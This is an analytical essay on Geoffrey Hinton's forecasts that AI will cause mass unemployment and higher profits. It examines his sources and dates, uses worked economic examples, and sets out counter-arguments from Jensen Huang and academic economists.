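# Geoffrey Hinton on AI, mass unemployment and capitalism

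## What Hinton said, and when he said it

In September 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the Financial Times that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". He expected "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", and thought a few people would become much richer while most became poorer. "That's not AI's fault," he said, "that is the capitalist system." Ma (2025) reported the interview in the business magazine Fortune, under the title *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*.

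Hinton was born in London in 1947 and spent his career on artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. They learn from examples by strengthening some connections and weakening others, without anyone writing out the rules. The idea was unfashionable for a long time. Many researchers thought that intelligence was essentially reasoning, and that machines would need some form of logic to do it. When the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked him in June 2025 why people call him the godfather of AI, Hinton replied that not many people had believed in making neural networks work, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). The approach has since succeeded, and ChatGPT and its rivals are neural networks. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

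Hinton told the Financial Times that he left Google because he was 75, could no longer program as well as he used to, and had a lot left to watch on Netflix. Since he was leaving anyway, he thought he could talk about the risks of AI. The earlier explanation, still common in the press, is that he left in order to speak freely about those risks. Fore (2026) repeated it in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, published in Fortune, which had already printed Hinton's denial.

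Hinton is not an economist, and many of his warnings concern machines that escape human control. In October 2023, for example, he told the television programme 60 Minutes that AI systems would be able to manipulate people (Fortune, 2023). People listen to his view of jobs because any forecast of unemployment from AI starts with a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and he has a good claim to attention on that subject. Politicians are among those who listen, and Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that he addressed an AI briefing for senators at the US Capitol on 16 September 2026.

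But a job can survive a machine that does much of its work. Whether it does depends on customers, employers and laws as well as on software, so Hinton's expertise is less useful here. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) reported that Hinton had admitted an earlier forecast about radiologists was mistaken.

### The dates

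The Financial Times interview appeared on Friday 5 September 2025. Entrepreneur's *77-Year-Old ‘Godfather of AI’ Says His Girlfriend Dumped Him Via ChatGPT* gives the day as Friday, but Brown (2025), in the Church Times press column *Tech firms bet on need for imaginary friends*, places the interview in the Financial Times's Saturday "Lunch with" series. They could both be correct if the piece went online on Friday and appeared in print the next day.

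Ma's report followed on Saturday 6 September, and Fortune China (2025) carried it on the 9th. Fortune ran the story again under the same headline on 12 January 2026. *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026) reports no new interview and ends with a note that a previous version ran on 6 September 2025.

One copy of the 2025 article has a Fortune web address that contains a date in May 2023, but its text is dated 6 September 2025 and the photograph at the top shows Hinton giving his Nobel lecture in December 2024. The original September link to Ma's article now leads to the January text.

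The dates matter because Ma's article did more than quote Hinton. It also summarised the job market, and the January version repeats the September summary almost word for word. The September version said layoffs had not spiked "for now", and the January version drops that qualifier. The September text also cited a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, which found that companies using AI were much more likely to retrain employees than to fire them, though it also pointed to more layoffs "in the coming months". The January text adds that the survey dates from "the time" of the interview, but still places the rise in layoffs in the coming months. Someone reading it that winter could easily mistake a four-month-old description of the labour market for a current one.

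In November 2025 Hinton discussed AI with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. Fore wrote about the discussion in December, and Fortune reissued that article too, on 16 August 2026. Within hours the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published *«عراب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يحذر* (2026), which presented the nine-month-old remarks as "new warnings". It also says Hinton considers mass unemployment inevitable, whereas at Georgetown he had said "it seems very likely to a large number of people".

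### Which remark came from which interview

Ma's article draws on several conversations and on Fortune's own reporting, which are easy to confuse. Hinton returned to the subject that autumn, when a Bloomberg television interviewer asked whether the huge investments in AI could pay off without destroying jobs. He said he believed they could not, and that "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor" (Fortune, 2025). The table lists the remarks in order, with the two items that lack an interview at the end.

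| Remark | Occasion | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| If doctors were five times as efficient, people could have five times as much health care for the same price | The Diary of a CEO (podcast), June 2025 | Hinton's |
| AI companies care more about short-term profits than about long-term consequences | Fortune, August 2025 | Ma's paraphrase |
| AI will bring massive unemployment and higher profits, and the capitalist system is at fault | Financial Times, September 2025 | Hinton's |
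| A universal basic income "won't deal with human dignity" | Financial Times, September 2025 | Hinton's, in a sentence of Ma's |
| Nobody knows what is going to happen | Financial Times, September 2025 | Hinton's |
| Making money from AI means replacing human labour | Bloomberg television, October 2025 | Hinton's |
| Predicting the future of AI is like driving in fog | Georgetown University, November 2025 | Hinton's |
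| AI will take over mundane tasks and spare some highly skilled jobs | None given | Ma's paraphrase |
| Opportunities are shrinking at the entry level | None; not a remark of Hinton's | Ma's summary of evidence |

The last row is the most problematic because the sentence about entry-level jobs is Ma's own reading of the evidence in September 2025. Hinton's claim was about mundane tasks, which people do at every age. If young workers are faring worse, that is consistent with his view, but it does not confirm a prediction he made about them, because the article quotes no such prediction.

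According to Ma, Hinton rejected a universal basic income as an answer to the loss of work in the Financial Times interview. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Hinton's remark about health care is often quoted alongside the others, but it does not come from that interview.

Brown also quoted the central passage directly from the Financial Times, a week after the interview. His wording matches Ma's on the rich replacing workers, most people becoming poorer and the capitalist system, but it lacks the sentence about massive unemployment and profits. Brown joined the sentences on either side of it without marking a cut, most likely because he was short of space. His column therefore independently confirms who Hinton expected to gain and what he blamed, but not what he said about unemployment.

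### A forecast with no date

In the same interview Hinton said that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly". Taken literally, this applies to Hinton too, since he had introduced his own prediction with the words "What's actually going to happen".

A more charitable reading is that he may be fairly confident about the direction of events, because he thinks he knows what employers want from AI, but quite unsure how far and how fast things will go. His other remarks are consistent with this. At Georgetown, Fore reported, he compared prediction to driving in fog, where a driver sees clearly for 100 yards and nothing at 200. By his account, we can see the next year or two fairly well, but nobody knows what things will be like in a decade. He had expressed similar uncertainty earlier, in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he says "Nobody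 really knows what's going to happen" and describes himself as just sounding the alarm.

Even on the kinder reading, the forecast is very hard to score, because it gives no date, size or country. If unemployment in the United States were 4% today and 7% in 2030, a great many more people would be out of work, but ordinary recessions have caused rises as large, so it is unclear whether this would count as "massive". It is also unclear how to score the forecast if this happened in the United States but not in Japan. And if nothing had happened by 2030, Hinton's defenders could reply that he never gave a date and that it might still happen, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

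Hinton was predicting technological unemployment, meaning the loss of jobs because machines or software do the work. A rise in unemployment would not be enough to prove him right, because a recession could have caused the losses, even if employers mentioned AI when they announced the cuts.

Other people have been more specific than Hinton. In remarks Fore reported in December 2025, Senator Mark Warner warned that unemployment among recent college graduates could go "as high as 25%" in the next two to three years. Anyone will be able to check this by the end of 2028, though the words "as high as" mean that a figure of 15% would not clearly prove him wrong. Sanders put the number of American jobs at risk at nearly 100 million, an estimate that came partly from ChatGPT and for which Fore gives no date.

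A precise forecast is easier to prove wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned of a "white-collar bloodbath". In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, counted this as a miss for Amodei. The same data don't count against Hinton's forecast, because he never said that anything would have happened by July 2026, but that is not a point in its favour. Readers can still check whether unemployment, profits and pay are moving in the direction he described, which is a weaker test than a deadline but much better than none.

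### The economic terms

Applying that test takes four terms from economics.

- The **unemployment rate** is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one, divided by the number who either have a job or are looking. People who give up looking drop out of both counts, so workers can lose their jobs to AI without adding to the rate for long.
- **Productivity** is output per worker, or per hour of work.
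- **Capital** means assets that produce income, such as machines, software, data centres and company shares.
- The **labour share** is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital.

In a simple example, a firm has ten workers, who each produce goods worth $100 a day and earn $60. With no other costs, the firm takes in $1,000 a day, pays $600 in wages and keeps $400 as profit, so the labour share is 60%. The firm then installs an AI system, assumed to cost nothing, and each worker's output rises to $125 a day while wages stay the same.

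If customers want no more than before, the firm needs only eight workers. It still takes in $1,000, pays out $480 and keeps $520. If customers will buy everything that ten workers can make, the firm keeps all ten, takes in $1,250, pays out $600 and keeps $650. Two people lose their jobs in the one case and nobody does in the other. Yet the labour share falls to exactly 48% in both, because it equals the wage divided by output per worker:

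60 / 125 = 0.48

Profits rise more when nobody loses a job, so a huge rise in profits would not be evidence that massive unemployment is coming. A falling labour share doesn't by itself make workers poorer either, since the ten who keep their jobs still earn $60 a day. For most people to become poorer, as Hinton expects, wages have to fall or many people have to stop earning them.

The AI system in this example doesn't determine whether the workers can raise their wage. If they could push it up to $75, the labour share would return to 60%, with the same system and the same customers.

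In his few sentences to the Financial Times, Hinton answers two separate questions, whether the jobs will disappear and what would be to blame if they did, and he could be right about one and wrong about the other. He blames the capitalist system, but the cause could also be the technology itself, or the particular laws and agreements under which companies use it.

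## Hinton's case: AI replaces office workers and owners keep the gain

Hinton has given his reasons for expecting mass unemployment a piece at a time, in several interviews. Put together, they make an argument with five steps:

1. AI can do mundane intellectual labour, which is Hinton's phrase for routine office and knowledge work, such as answering letters or preparing legal documents.
2. One person with an AI assistant can then do the work of several.
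3. For most of this work, demand will not grow enough to keep them all employed.
4. Companies are investing so much in AI that they can earn it back only by replacing workers.
5. The companies that supply and use the AI gain, and the workers they replace lose.

The numbering is not Hinton's. He made most of the argument in a June 2025 podcast with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, and added the point about investment that autumn.

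### Ditch diggers and bank tellers

People have long feared that machines would take their jobs, and so far new jobs have appeared. Hinton accepts this and agrees that after cash machines arrived, the usual example, many bank tellers kept their jobs and moved on to more interesting work. But he thinks AI will be more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can now make a living digging ditches with a spade, because a machine digs them far better.

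Hinton thinks routine office workers are more like ditch diggers than bank tellers. Cash machines took over only one of the many things tellers did, whereas ditch diggers had little to sell except their strength. He told Bartlett that mundane intellectual labour is now "like having strong muscles".

The comparison with ditch diggers alone gives no reason to expect mass unemployment. When machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to jobs that needed a mind, and many of the ditch diggers' grandchildren worked in offices. Hinton replies that this time workers will have no similar jobs to move to. If AI can do all mundane intellectual labour, a clerk who loses one job cannot retrain for another kind of clerical work, because AI will do that too. Only very skilled people could fill the new jobs. At Georgetown he accepted that AI would create some jobs, but Fore reported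 that he did not expect them to come close to the number it eliminates.

That argument depends heavily on the word "all". If AI could do 80% of routine office tasks, employers would still need people for the other 20%, and might build new jobs around them. Hinton also thinks some kinds of work are safer than others. He expects paralegals to lose their jobs soon but recommends plumbing, because he thinks it will be a long time before machines match people at physical manipulation. In principle, some office workers could therefore move to manual trades. But a 55-year-old paralegal might not make a good plumber, and a rush of new plumbers would lower plumbers' earnings.

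Hinton also thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything, would leave no work that only people can do. He guessed that it would arrive in 10 to 20 years but said it could take 50. His forecast about office workers requires only an AI that can handle letters, calls and documents.

### The niece who answers letters

Hinton's best example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to read the complaint, think about how to reply and write the letter, which took 25 minutes. Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot, checks the letter it writes and occasionally tells it to revise something. The whole process takes five minutes.

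In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, she could once answer 18 letters, and she can now answer 90. To answer 90 complaints a day, the health service would once have needed five people like her and would now need one. Bartlett raised the popular saying that AI won't take your job, but a human using AI will. Hinton agreed, but said that for many jobs this means far fewer humans.

In the same conversation, he also supposed that one person with an AI assistant might do the work of ten. The ten is an illustration, and the five comes from one relative's experience of one task, so neither number measures office work in general.

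Job losses also depend on how much of the job the task takes up. Suppose letters fill only half of the niece's time, and the rest goes on meetings and phone calls that AI doesn't speed up. Work that used to take her ten hours now takes six, with five for the meetings and calls and one for the letters. Her productivity rises by two thirds instead of fivefold, and the health service can do without two people in five instead of four in five. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a clip from the Big Technology podcast, Hinton admitted that he had made the mistake of assuming that radiologists only read scans.

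### How many workers remain

Whether one letter writer replaces five also depends on how many letters there are to answer. The **elasticity of demand** measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to price. At an elasticity of 1, people respond to a lower price by buying just enough more to keep their total spending the same. At 0, they buy no more than before.

Hinton himself told Bartlett that doctors are an exception because demand for health care is elastic, but that "most jobs, I think, are not like that".

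A simple rule shows what is at stake. Suppose productivity rises A-fold and the price falls in proportion, to 1/A of what it was. If the elasticity of demand is ε, people then buy A^ε times as much. Each worker produces A times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

A is 5 for the niece's letters. A business that started with 100 workers and became five times as productive would end up as follows.

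| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Output compared with before | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45 |
| 1 | 5.0 times | 100 |
| 1.2 | 6.9 times | 138 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy more than twice as much, but over half of the workers still lose their jobs. Hinton's critics therefore have to show that sales grow at least as fast as productivity, not just that people buy more when prices fall.

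Even with better AI, whether the number of jobs falls or rises depends on whether ε is below or above 1. If one person could do the work of ten, the 45 workers in the table would become 32, but the 138 would become 158. An expert on AI may be able to estimate A, but would have to study customers to estimate ε.

The complaint letters probably belong near the top of the table. Patients don't normally pay for a reply to a complaint, so cheaper replies give them no reason to complain more. They might complain more for another reason, such as having a chatbot to write the complaint for them, but it would take five times as many complaints to keep all five people busy.

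Hinton said on Big Technology that one has to ask whether the market for each kind of work is elastic, and he gave call centres as an example where it isn't. People ring up to query a bill or ask for a cheaper account, and the staff, who are often badly paid and poorly trained, don't always know the answer. He expects AI to do the job better and replace all of them.

The interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, replied with an argument he attributed to people who work on AI for customer service. They find that once AI handles simple requests such as forgotten passwords, the calls that reach a person get longer, because staff no longer have to hurry customers off the phone. To take invented numbers, if AI took 60% of the calls and the rest lasted two and a half times as long, the call centre would need as many hours of human work as before. People who build such software have an interest in saying that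 it doesn't destroy jobs, but Kantrowitz was right that companies can use the time they save to provide a better service, even if nobody calls more often.

Hinton supports his claim about most jobs with two examples, letters of complaint and call centres, and otherwise presents it as his opinion. That is rather little evidence for a claim about hundreds of occupations.

### If prices do not fall

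The rule assumes that AI speeds up the whole job and costs next to nothing, and that wages stay the same. It also assumes that the elasticity stays constant while the price falls by 80%, though economists usually estimate elasticities from much smaller changes. And the rule covers only one market. If four in five letter writers lose their jobs but all of them find other work, unemployment doesn't rise.

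The assumption about prices matters most here because it conflicts with the last step of Hinton's argument, that owners will keep the benefit of higher productivity. If prices fall in proportion to productivity, customers get the whole benefit and owners get none.

Suppose instead that a firm keeps half of what it saves. To keep the sums simple, let wages be its only cost, let it start with no profit, and let the elasticity be 1. The price falls to 60% of the old price instead of 20%, and customers buy 1.67 times as much instead of five times:

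1.67 / 5 = 0.33

The firm needs 33 of its 100 workers. It takes in the same money as before, pays a third of the wages and keeps the other two thirds as profit. If it had passed on the whole saving, all 100 would have kept their jobs.

This is very close to a worked version of Hinton's forecast. Massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits arrive together because prices stay up. It also shows that workers can't rely on elastic demand to save their jobs, since demand won't grow much if firms don't cut prices. Hinton's exception for doctors depends on the same point, because he assumed patients would get the whole saving. He did not explain why other firms could keep the savings when a competitor could undercut them.

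### The trillion-dollar bet

Hinton expects companies to use AI to replace workers, rather than to help them produce more, because they have to earn back what they have spent on it. In his Bloomberg interview of October 2025, he said that the obvious way to make money from AI, apart from charging fees for chatbots, is to replace workers with something cheaper. He thought the big companies were betting on massive job replacement "because that's where the big money is going to be".

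Ma (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon expected to raise their capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in the next fiscal year, and that OpenAI had announced infrastructure deals worth $1 trillion. At Georgetown a few weeks later, Hinton estimated the investment in data centres and chips at roughly a trillion dollars and asked where companies would get the money.

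Suppose the AI industry needs roughly $300 billion a year from its customers to run a trillion dollars' worth of equipment, replace what wears out and give investors a return. Chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month would bring in that much if 1.25 billion people paid for one. AI companies could also raise it by replacing 10 million workers, if each costs an employer $60,000 a year and the software that does the same job is priced at $30,000. Investors might find this second option attractive.

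AI companies could also raise the money without replacing workers, by charging $3,000 a year for a tool that helps an office worker get more done and selling it for 100 million office workers. If the tool made a worker paid $60,000 a year 10% more productive, it would be worth about $6,000 a year to the employer, twice its price.

According to Quartz, Hinton believes that the strongest financial incentive lies in replacing labour, not in subscriptions or productivity tools. But an employer who buys a productivity tool must still decide whether to cut staff or sell more, and that depends on demand. AI companies need to sell something valuable, but that doesn't show whether their customers will end up with fewer workers. The investment argument therefore adds less to Hinton's case than it appears to, because the investment can pay off without job losses if demand is elastic enough.

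Hinton has also made both a stronger and a weaker version of the claim. On Bloomberg he said he believed the investments could not pay off without destroying jobs. At Georgetown he said that selling AI to do workers' jobs would be "one of the main sources of money", which is much easier to defend.

Even the stronger version concerns what companies hope for, and mass unemployment would follow only if their trillion-dollar bet succeeds. Fore cited a November 2025 estimate by the bank HSBC that OpenAI would not make a profit until at least 2030 and might need more than $207 billion to support its growth. If AI can't replace many workers, and Hinton is right that nothing else will pay for it, investors will lose heavily.

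### Who gains and who loses

Hinton told Bartlett that in a society that shared things fairly, a big increase in productivity should make everybody better off. Instead, he expects the people AI replaces to be worse off, while the companies that supply and use the AI will be better off. He expects this to widen the gap between rich and poor, and he thinks a big gap makes for a nasty society.

If an employer replaces a worker who costs $60,000 a year with an AI that costs $30,000, the employer saves $30,000 a year, the AI supplier takes in $30,000, and the worker loses $60,000 a year until they find another job. A cheaper AI would shift some of the gain from the supplier to the employer but wouldn't help the worker.

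This is a more modest claim than the one Hinton made to the Financial Times three months later, that AI would make "most people poorer". The argument he gave Bartlett covers the people who lose their jobs, and perhaps their families. Many others would keep their jobs or live on pensions, and some would pay lower prices. To show that most people will be poorer, Hinton needs to add something to the argument. He could say that former office workers will compete for the remaining jobs and drive down wages for everyone who does them. That might happen, but how far wages would fall depends on how many people lose their jobs and what other work they can do.

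### What "the capitalist system" means

In June 2025, three months before he blamed the capitalist system, Hinton said that capitalism had "done very well for us" and had produced lots of good things. He added that it needs to be very well regulated.

He could mean private ownership itself, in which case the remedy would be for someone else to own the companies. He could mean the pursuit of profit without enough regulation, which calls for better rules. Or he could mean that society shares the gains unequally, in which case replacing workers might be fine if they received some of the benefit.

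Blaming private ownership would be hard to reconcile with Hinton's praise of capitalism and with his wish to regulate private companies, which assumes that they will go on existing. His sentence in the Financial Times fits that reading only if read alone. His best example also counts against it. Hinton didn't say who runs the health service where his niece works, but if it is public, it has no shareholders and still needs only one letter writer where it used to need five. A different owner might spend the savings differently, say on nurses, but still wouldn't need the other four letter writers.

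Hinton has said most about regulation. He wants rules that let companies profit only by doing things that are good for people in general. He said that Google Search didn't need regulating, because it simply made information available, but that YouTube does, because it attracts clicks by showing people more and more extreme material. He also worried that companies own some of the politicians who should write the rules.

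It is much less clear what such a rule would look like for jobs. A government could hardly stop the niece from answering a letter in five minutes. When Bartlett mentioned that the International Monetary Fund had called for policies to prevent mass job losses, Hinton asked whether it had any idea what those policies should be. Bartlett said no. Hinton said that was the problem and that "it's not obvious what to do about it". He favours regulation but did not propose any to prevent job losses.

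When Hinton talks about work, he usually talks about how the gains are shared. In an interview with PBS after he left Google, he said that higher productivity should help everybody but might just help the rich. He made the same point to Bartlett in 2025. According to Ma, Hinton said on Bloomberg that the problem lies in "how we organize society". Quartz reported his warning that inequality could grow dramatically unless governments and managers intervene.

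His words therefore support both readings together, that the pursuit of profit leads companies to replace workers and that society then shares the proceeds badly. "The capitalist system" is a reasonable shorthand for these two problems, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Better sharing would deal with the poverty Hinton predicts but not the unemployment, which is why he doubts that a basic income would be enough.

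### Are companies legally obliged to seek profit?

As another reason to blame the system, Hinton told Bartlett that big companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits". Bartlett suggested that we almost can't blame the company in that case. If Hinton were right, a manager who kept four unneeded letter writers out of kindness would be breaking the law.

American law gives him some support. In 1916 Henry Ford was withholding special dividends from Ford Motor Company shareholders, saying he wanted to employ more people and make cheaper cars. Two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a case about Craigslist, a Delaware court held that directors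 of an ordinary for-profit company may not openly adopt a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders.

But directors who must run a company for its shareholders don't have to choose the most profitable option every time. The Michigan judges who awarded the dividend also refused to stop Ford from expanding his factories because, they said, judges are not business experts. Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally leave such decisions to directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. A board that kept its staff because it thought layoffs would harm the service would be very unlikely to lose in court. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court also said that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote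 the success of the company for the benefit of its members, and to consider employees' interests in doing so.

The claim fits some of the leading AI companies especially badly. Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. According to the summary of his June 2026 podcast in Lifeboat Foundation's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton nevertheless applied a similar argument to Anthropic, about the "fiduciary" position of a publicly traded AI lab. A public benefit corporation can sell its shares to the public and remain one, so its directors would still have to balance these interests.

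So the law allows companies to replace workers, but it seldom forces them to. The pressure comes mostly from shareholders, who can vote directors out, and from competitors with lower costs, who can take a company's customers. Hinton himself pointed to competition when he explained to Bartlett why nobody would slow AI down. His argument would be nearly as strong if it relied on competition instead of the law, but managers would then have some choice and bear some of the blame.

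### His remarks in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that Hinton spoke at the Sana AI Summit in New York, which the AI company Sana (2026) held on 21 May. He discussed jobs in more detail in the Big Technology interview, published in early June. According to the extract *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety*, he said there that AI was "probably going to cause massive unemployment" and that nobody knows for sure. "Probably" is weaker than his wording in the Financial Times, but he had hedged that forecast too, so it would be a mistake to read much into the change.

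His reasoning had developed more than his forecast. In June 2025 he brought up elasticity to explain why doctors were different. A year later he used it to distinguish one kind of work from another, and to explain why he had been wrong about radiologists. That makes his view easier to test, because anyone can check whether demand for a service has grown as it became cheaper to provide.

In October, Hinton answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November, *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (International Business Times, 2026) reported his view that leading AI executives understand the technology's dangers but put profits first. He was speaking about safety in general, and thought a serious incident might force governments to impose stronger controls.

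Late that month he reportedly said that he did not think the leaders of AI companies meant to cause mass unemployment, and that it was an unintended consequence of their pursuit of enormous profits. The evidence for this remark is weak. It comes from 新浪财经's *辛顿说失业是AI巨头赚钱的副作用，这是真的吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site that cites a 25 November report by the technology outlet InfoQ. According to a notice at the end, AI generated the text from public information, so the wording may not be Hinton's.

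If he did say it, it is partly consistent with what he told Bloomberg, that the big companies were betting on massive job replacement. A company may intend to sell software that does the work of call-centre staff without wanting those people to stay unemployed. But if executives expect their customers to replace workers on a massive scale, and their own returns depend on it, they can't claim to be surprised by the unemployment, even if they didn't intend it.

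## The case that markets will create new work and spread the gains

Hinton's argument ends when the health service no longer needs four of its five letter writers. People who expect markets to create new work point out that whoever now has the money that used to pay those four will probably spend it, and that the four are free to do something else.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia firmly holds this view. "AI automates tasks away, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs," he said in July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (2026). He expects companies to use their higher productivity to produce more, and to hire people as they grow. In May 2026, he had also said that AI would create many jobs, eliminate some and affect all of them, according to the transcript in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026).

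Academic economists have worked out the argument in more detail. Its four parts rest on different assumptions, so one could fail while the others hold.

### People spend what they save

Suppose a family pays an accountant $1,000 a year, and software cuts the price to $400. The family can spend the other $600 on something else, perhaps restaurant meals, and restaurants need cooks and waiters. The elasticity rule leaves out these new jobs.

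Farming is the usual historical example. Roughly 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Over that time, Americans spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on cars, health care and holidays, and people found work providing those.

But the $600 doesn't have to end up as wages. If the family spends it on an AI tutor, very little of it may go to workers. If the accountancy firm keeps its price at $1,000, the saving goes to the firm's owners, who might eat out more or buy shares in a data centre.

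Some evidence suggests that companies expand when they adopt AI. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025), Philippe Aghion, Simon Bunel and colleagues studied French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 and found that their sales and employment grew, although some uses of AI reduced employment. Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on how new technology displaces old. The result is encouraging, but it may not mean more jobs overall, because a firm can grow by taking customers from rivals, who then cut staff. The French firms also adopted AI before ChatGPT existed.

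### Jobs that do not exist yet

New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. A company that replaces ten customer-service staff with a chatbot might hire two people to test its answers and handle complaints from customers it has misled. The other eight would need work elsewhere, and some may find it in occupations nobody has thought of yet.

David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues traced the history of American job titles in *New Frontiers* (2024) and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 were doing kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. But they also found that automation had reduced demand for labour more strongly since about 1980 than before, while innovations that help workers had not become any better at raising that demand.

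Huang told the Milken Institute audience that building chip plants, computer plants and data centres had created hundreds of thousands of jobs for the next four or five years. These are real jobs, but many of the builders will have to find other work when construction ends.

The case depends heavily on how fast AI displaces workers. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could displace about 15 million Americans over the next decade, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. That averages 125,000 a month. US employers normally lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month, and most of them find other jobs. If the same 15 million lost their jobs in two years, the average would be 625,000 a month, and new occupations would have much less time to appear.

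### Does Hinton assume a fixed amount of work?

The **lump of labour fallacy** is the belief that the amount of work to do is fixed, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. The economist David Schloss named it in 1891. It is a fallacy because the amount of work depends on what people want and can pay for, and both can grow.

Huang thinks his opponents make this mistake. He told the Milken audience that if humanity would never want more work done than it wants today, he would "concede" that automation leads to unemployment. He then listed things people still want, such as an end to a great deal of suffering.

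When Hinton spoke to Bartlett, he answered arguments of this kind by asking "what new jobs is it going to create?" He was asking about an AI that could do both the old office jobs and the new ones. His argument would be poor if he meant that there will be no new jobs because nobody can name them, since nobody in 1940 could have named web design.

Suppose a town needs 1,000 hours of office work a week, and people do all of it. A few years later the town is more ambitious and wants 5,000 hours' worth, but AI does the equivalent of 4,600, which leaves 400 hours for people. Hinton can accept everything Huang says about ambition and still expect unemployment, so he does not simply commit the fallacy.

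But Hinton needs a stronger premise than "AI can do the work". AI must also do it more cheaply than people would, and the work AI can't do must be too little to keep people employed. The other two parts of the market argument are objections to these two conditions.

### The tasks that AI leaves

A lawyer charges $1,000 for a case that takes her eight hours of drafting and two hours of advising the client, which works out to $100 an hour. An AI takes over the drafting at almost no cost. She can now handle five cases in the same ten hours, so even if the fee falls to $400, she earns $200 an hour. Her advice has become the **bottleneck**, the step that limits total output, and it is worth more than before.

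She needs five times as many clients. If the lower fee only doubles the number of cases in her town, four in ten lawyers could handle them all, and those without work would start cutting their fees.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, where Hinton also taught, developed the idea in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). The title refers to the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, one bad part that ruined everything else. In their model the quality of a product is the quality of each task multiplied together. Suppose a report needs research and writing, and a worker with ten hours gives five to each and scores 0.5 on both:

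0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If an AI takes over the research and also scores 0.5, the worker can put all ten hours into the writing and score 1:

0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The report is twice as good, although the AI is no better at research than the worker was. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, job losses are exaggerated by measures of exposure, which count the tasks in an occupation that AI could do. Their result concerns partial automation. Once the AI can write the report too, the worker has no task left to concentrate on, so a job can become more valuable for years and then disappear rather suddenly.

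Even if people keep some tasks, they may not get both more jobs and better pay. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson compared accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations in which computers had taken over routine work. Accounting clerks were left with tasks that needed more expertise, so their pay rose but their numbers fell. The tasks left to inventory clerks needed less expertise, so more people could do the job, and their numbers rose while their pay fell.

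Huang argues that a job has a purpose as well as tasks, and that the purpose remains when a machine does the tasks. He admits that some jobs, such as answering the telephone, are "just basically the task". A restaurant receptionist who no longer takes bookings can look after the diners, but a call centre worker has no similar work to turn to. Hinton's two best examples, call centre work and answering letters of complaint, are jobs of this kind, so the two men disagree less about them than about the rest of the economy.

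### When AI is better at everything

The fourth part of the argument, which comes from trade theory, applies even if AI can do every job better than people can. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, because that country does best by concentrating on what it is best at. The economist Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024).

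Suppose an AI server can produce ten technical drawings or 20 letters in an hour, and a person can produce one drawing or ten letters. The server is better at both, but if the person writes ten letters, the server has half an hour free to make five more drawings. The person gives up fewer drawings than the server would to write the same letters. This is called a **comparative advantage** in letters, and it makes the person worth hiring.

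This only works if computing is scarce. If the owner had as many servers as anyone could use, some could write the letters and others could make the drawings, and nobody would need the person. When servers are scarce, the most an employer would pay the person is the cost of the server time that the person saves. At a rent of $60 an hour for the server, that is

$60 × 10 / 20 = $30 an hour

The next table shows what happens to this maximum wage when the AI or the price of computing changes. The faster AI is faster at both jobs.

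| Situation | Server rent per hour | Letters per server-hour | Highest possible wage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | 20 | $30 |
| AI becomes ten times as fast | $60 | 200 | $3 |
| Servers become ten times as cheap | $6 | 20 | $3 |
| Both | $6 | 200 | $0.30 |
| AI becomes ten times as fast and servers ten times as expensive | $600 | 200 | $30 |

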